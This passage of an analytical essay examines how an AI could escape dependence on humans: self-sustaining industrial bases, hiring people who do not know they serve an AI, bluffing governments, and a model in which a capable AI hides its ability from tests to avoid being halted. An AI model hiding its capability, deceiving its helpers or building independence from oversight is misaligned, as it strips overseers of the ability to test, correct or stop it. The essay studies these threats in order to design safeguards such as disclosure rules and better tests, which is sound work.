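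An AI could also try to reduce its dependence without fighting. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers a machine-run industry in space, which would not need air or farmland. The industry would take decades or even a century to build, and for most of that time it would rely on Earth's factories, energy and equipment. People could withhold these, but the industry would need them less with each new stage.

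### A small base that could regrow

Shulman also considers a shorter route to independence. An AI would not need to automate the whole world economy if it had a few remote sites with enough equipment to make the tools that make other tools. After a war that destroyed everything else, such a site could slowly rebuild industry.

The site would have to make new equipment faster than its existing equipment wore out. Suppose a tenth of its equipment wears out every year. If it can replace 12 per cent a year, it grows by 2 per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years. At 8 per cent it slowly shrinks, and at 30 per cent it doubles in less than four years.

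Shulman says such a base would have to be very large with current technology. A base that lacked even one essential machine or chemical would stop growing once its stocks ran out. He imagines that advanced AI might shrink the necessary machinery into flexible equipment like a much better 3D printer. This equipment could be less efficient than today's specialised factories, as long as it made parts faster than they wore out. Stored chips could keep the base going for some years, especially if the AI ran smaller versions of itself that needed fewer chips.

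An AI might also use engineered organisms, because living things already grow and repair themselves from common materials. If it could design organisms that did physical work or ran computations, it might not need factories. Shulman puts less weight on this possibility because people doubt that it would work. Nobody has built a small industrial base of either kind, and a large one would be easy to find and bomb.

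### Measuring dependence

Cotra wants somebody to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people it needs, then repeat the count as robots take over more of the work. The map would show how much of the work in a chip factory or power station people still do. She would also track how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee would also look at the number of humanoids, but mainly at their cost and how often they need repairs. If robots in general improved quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential for the last part of many jobs.

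Cotra would change her mind about robots if general-purpose robot software stopped improving over the next few years. Lee would change his if cheap, reliable humanoid robots spread quickly. Even robots with clumsy hands would count, because factories could fit their machines with bigger knobs.

The number of workers an AI needs could be a misleading measure of people's leverage over it. If that number fell from 20 million to 100,000, the remaining workers could still shut down production if they were chip technicians with years of training, but the AI could easily replace labourers who took instructions through earpieces. A useful measure would therefore include how long it takes to train a replacement and how much output would fall in the meantime.

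Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI could survive alone. AIs would do most of the research and robots would be everywhere, but a few people would still do odd jobs along the supply chain, and it would be unclear how much those jobs mattered. A company could test this by keeping people out of a factory for a month, but few owners would risk a month's output.

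## Whether human helpers would know whom they served

Workers who could stop an AI's supply chain can bargain with that power only if they know they have it. An AI would have little reason to tell its human helpers how much it needed them, and some might not even know they were working for an AI.

Suppose a cooling pump fails in a data centre, and the AI running there will lose a million dollars' worth of work unless somebody replaces the pump tonight. Only one technician can get there in time, and her usual fee is $500. She could ask for hundreds of thousands of dollars if she knew what the repair was worth, but if she thinks it is a routine job, she will ask for $500 and perhaps something extra for the late hour. If ten technicians could do the job, they would also have to know about one another to agree on a price. A technician who would never knowingly work for a hostile AI can refuse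 only if she knows who the customer is.

### What a helper may not know

A helper may not know who the employer is, what the work is for or how strong the employer will become. Each gap takes away a different power:

| What the helper does not know | What the helper cannot do |
|---|---|
| The employer's identity | Refuse on principle, report the employer or warn others |
| The purpose of the work | Judge what it is worth to the employer, or see that it is harmful |
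| The employer's future strength | Demand protection now against what the employer could do later |

People can know some things about the work they do for an AI without knowing others. A barista may know that an AI manages the café but not what it does with the profits. In Shulman's scenario, where AI systems secretly control their own servers, factory workers know which robots they are building but not who will command them.

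### Cortés's claim to speak for a king

Cortés presented himself to the peoples of Mexico as the envoy of a great king across the sea. The king had not sent him, and the largest Spanish force to follow him in 1520 came to arrest him. The claim still helped him because people who expected a powerful state to send more soldiers had reason to join him early and little reason to think that killing him would stop the others from coming.

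The Tlaxcaltecs had reason to question whom Cortés served in 1520, when he asked them for warriors to fight other Spaniards. They refused to send any but kept the alliance, because he was useful to them against the Aztecs whoever had sent him. They also had few ways to check what he told them. At first nearly every conversation passed through his interpreter, Malintzin, which made it hard to approach one group of Spaniards without another finding out.

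Tlaxcala most needed to know how many Spaniards would come later, and Cortés did not know that either. An AI that planned to copy itself might have a good estimate of its own growth and hide it from its human partner. It could also bluff, as Cortés did. For example, it could tell a government that refusing its demands would gain nothing because every later model would make the same ones. The government could hardly check this until those models existed.

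But Tlaxcala always knew it was working with Cortés, so it could withhold warriors from him or consider the Aztecs' offer. Someone who works for an AI but thinks her employer is an ordinary freight company has no such choices. She might ask for a raise or quit over ordinary complaints such as low pay, but the AI could pay her more or hire someone else.

### A marketplace for AI agents

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a website where AI agents could hire people for jobs that software cannot do, such as delivering a parcel. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. At least 99 were posted through connections meant for software. The site labelled the poster as human for all 99, and for 201 of the other 204.

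Some of those labels may have been right, since a person can also post jobs through such a connection. Two accounts looked more like AI agents working alone, and one of these was a coding assistant that advertised parts of its own work. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was directing either one. Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose, and some of the jobs involved fraud or impersonation. The median pay was $25 a worker, and the median job drew 29 applications, so anyone who refused a job on principle would have been easy to replace.

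By the end of May, the site labelled some posters as agents or bots. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) counted 72 listings with these labels among 779 offers of work, nearly all from RentAHuman. The 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Users or the platform assign the labels, which cannot show who designed a task, supervised it or benefited from it.

The posters often wanted to know much more about the workers. About 31 per cent of the listings asked for proof of identity, and 24 per cent required workers to use or verify an online account. Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75 per cent involved physical tasks, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of those with a human label. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats the difference as a hypothesis.

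Neither study shows that AI agents have hired many people. Both looked at advertisements, not finished work, and more than half of the listings in May were already cancelled. Two rival marketplaces had one job between them. RentAHuman's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, also mentions trials such as a laundromat with an AI manager.

### Shops and cafés with an AI manager

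Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, provides better evidence. In April 2026 it opened a gift shop run by an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) describes how Luna advertised on job sites, invited 20 candidates to telephone interviews and made offers to a handful, sometimes after about three minutes. Luna told applicants that it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it." An employer could have an innocent reason for not saying so at the start, since it might put off good applicants. Felix Johnson, who took one of the jobs, had been wary of AI scams in recruitment, and Moneywise reports his surprise at being hired by an AI.

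Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hires staff and manages the stock, while people make the coffee (AP, 2026). Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* describes a barista who thought the job advertisement, posted on 1 April, was a joke. He accepted the job after a half-hour interview with the AI.

These workers know that an AI manages them. They also have people to turn to if it treats them badly, because Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). They are therefore much better off than someone working for an AI that had escaped human control.

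Knowing what their manager is like seems to have given the San Francisco staff some freedom. Ryan reports that Luna monitors them through security cameras, but one worker told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity." The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it to look up the attendance policy it had written. A better model would presumably remember its own rules, which would leave the staff less freedom.

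### Working for an unknown sponsor

Shulman told Patel that an AI could contact people electronically, including criminals, and hire them under false appearances. Human agents already do this. In 2025 a London jury convicted three men of setting fire to a warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Two organisers, one of whom had dealt online with Russia's Wagner Group, admitted offences under national security law. Prosecutors charged the three men with arson, not with helping a foreign state, and the men may have seen the job as ordinary crime for money.

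Helpers can be wrong about what they are doing as well as whom they are doing it for. In 2017 two women poisoned Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. Both said the men who recruited them had told them they were filming a prank. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charges against both women, so no court gave a final verdict on whether this was true.

People who do not know they are working for a government can haggle over their fee, but they have no reason to ask for what a government would pay. They also have little leverage afterwards. If they knowingly committed a crime, going to the police would incriminate them, and they could tell the police little about the sponsor.

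### Why a capable AI might pretend to be weak

An AI that openly dealt with people could still hide how capable it was. In Mohseni's model, people test an AI and then either halt it or let it continue. A weak AI can only look weak, but a capable one can either show its ability or give something up to hide it, and the test may catch it hiding. People can't tell whether a capable AI is aligned, meaning that it shares their goals, and they think misalignment is likely enough that they would halt any AI they knew to be capable.

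Suppose continuing is worth 100 to a capable AI, hiding costs it 20, and the test catches half of the AIs that hide. An AI that shows its ability gets nothing, because people halt it. One that hides has an even chance of continuing, which is worth 50, and after paying the cost it is 30 better off. It therefore hides. More generally, if *V* is the value of continuing, ζ the cost of hiding and η the chance that the test detects it, a capable AI hides whenever

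ζ < (1 − η) × *V*.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that means well. It has slightly more reason to hide its ability, because it also values the good it expects to do for people if it continues. So in this model, finding that an AI has hidden its ability is no evidence that it is misaligned.

With these numbers, hiding is not worthwhile for a misaligned AI if the test catches more than 80 per cent of attempts. Hiding also works only while people have reason to trust an AI that looks weak. Suppose a weak AI benefits people by 5 and a capable one harms them by 10 on average. If the test catches half of those that hide, people should let AIs that look weak continue only if no more than half of all AIs are capable.

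The result also depends on people halting every AI they find to be capable, and Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Suppose people let an AI that admitted its ability continue under restrictions, and halted only those they caught hiding it. If continuing under restrictions were worth 40 to the AI in the example, it would do better to be honest, since hiding is worth only 30. But some of the honest AIs would still be misaligned, so the restrictions would have to be strong enough to contain them.

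An AI that people can halt has an incentive to look weaker than it is, whereas Cortés exaggerated his strength to attract allies. A power company that relied on tests of the AI's abilities might sell it electricity on easy terms, thinking it would never be strong enough to break them. An AI that wanted to attract allies and delay being halted might boast to its allies and look weak to its testers, but any of those allies could then expose it.

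### How long people could stay ignorant

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them learned what they had been working on only after the bombing of Hiroshima. The leaders of a large project can therefore hide its purpose from most of its workers for years. But the government could not hide the new towns it built for them, and Soviet spies learned a great deal from a few people who did know.

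Ignorance also made the work worse. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge stored material dangerously because nobody had explained the danger. He also recalled that a group doing calculations at Los Alamos worked nearly ten times as fast once he was allowed to tell them what the calculations were for. Once they understood the aim, they found better methods themselves.

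The Stockholm café had a smaller problem of this kind. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff caught the mistake because they knew what the eggs were for and what equipment the café had. If one stranger had bought the eggs and another had put them in the oven, perhaps neither would have objected. An AI that kept its helpers ignorant would have to notice such problems itself. More capable models would probably notice more of them, so this limit may weaken over time.

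Telling helpers more would make leaks more likely. If each informed person has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a project in a given year, the chance of exposure is about 10 per cent with 100 informed people and 63 per cent with 1,000. Cortés had to discuss his plans with captains and allies, but an AI could leave the planning to its copies, so no human would need to know the whole plan. People could still notice the project's buildings, deliveries and electricity use.

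One discovery could also alert many helpers at once. Mehta and Deshkumar found different RentAHuman accounts using the same templates. If a worker proved that one such job came from a hostile AI, the site could search for similar listings and warn everyone who had taken them. The warning would help little if the work was already finished, as it might be for a job that took an afternoon.

### What disclosure would restore

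If AI employers had to identify themselves, helpers could refuse to work for them or report them. RentAHuman's early labels show that such a rule would achieve little unless someone checked. Even if the label "AI agent" were correct, workers couldn't tell from it whether they were helping software order flour for a bakery or a system working for itself. An AI could also hire through a company with a human director. Workers would need to know who ultimately benefited, much as banks in many countries must find out who really owns a company that opens an account.

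Websites could do some of this checking for workers. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the 303 jobs. The rules flagged 52, only one of them wrongly. A website can also compare thousands of listings, whereas a worker sees only a few.

Disclosing that an employer is an AI would not by itself give replaceable workers much leverage. If nine in ten of RentAHuman's registered workers refused to work for an AI, about 54,000 would remain, and they would undercut one another unless they acted together. YeckehZaare cites earlier tools that helped online workers act together by showing how employers had treated others. Disclosure would give more leverage to a dozen technicians who learned from it that only they could keep an AI's cooling systems running.

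Governments and power companies would gain most from knowing how strong the AI was likely to become, because they could demand guarantees before supplying what it needed to grow. To find out, they would need tests that caught most attempts to hide ability, or rules under which a capable AI did better by being honest.
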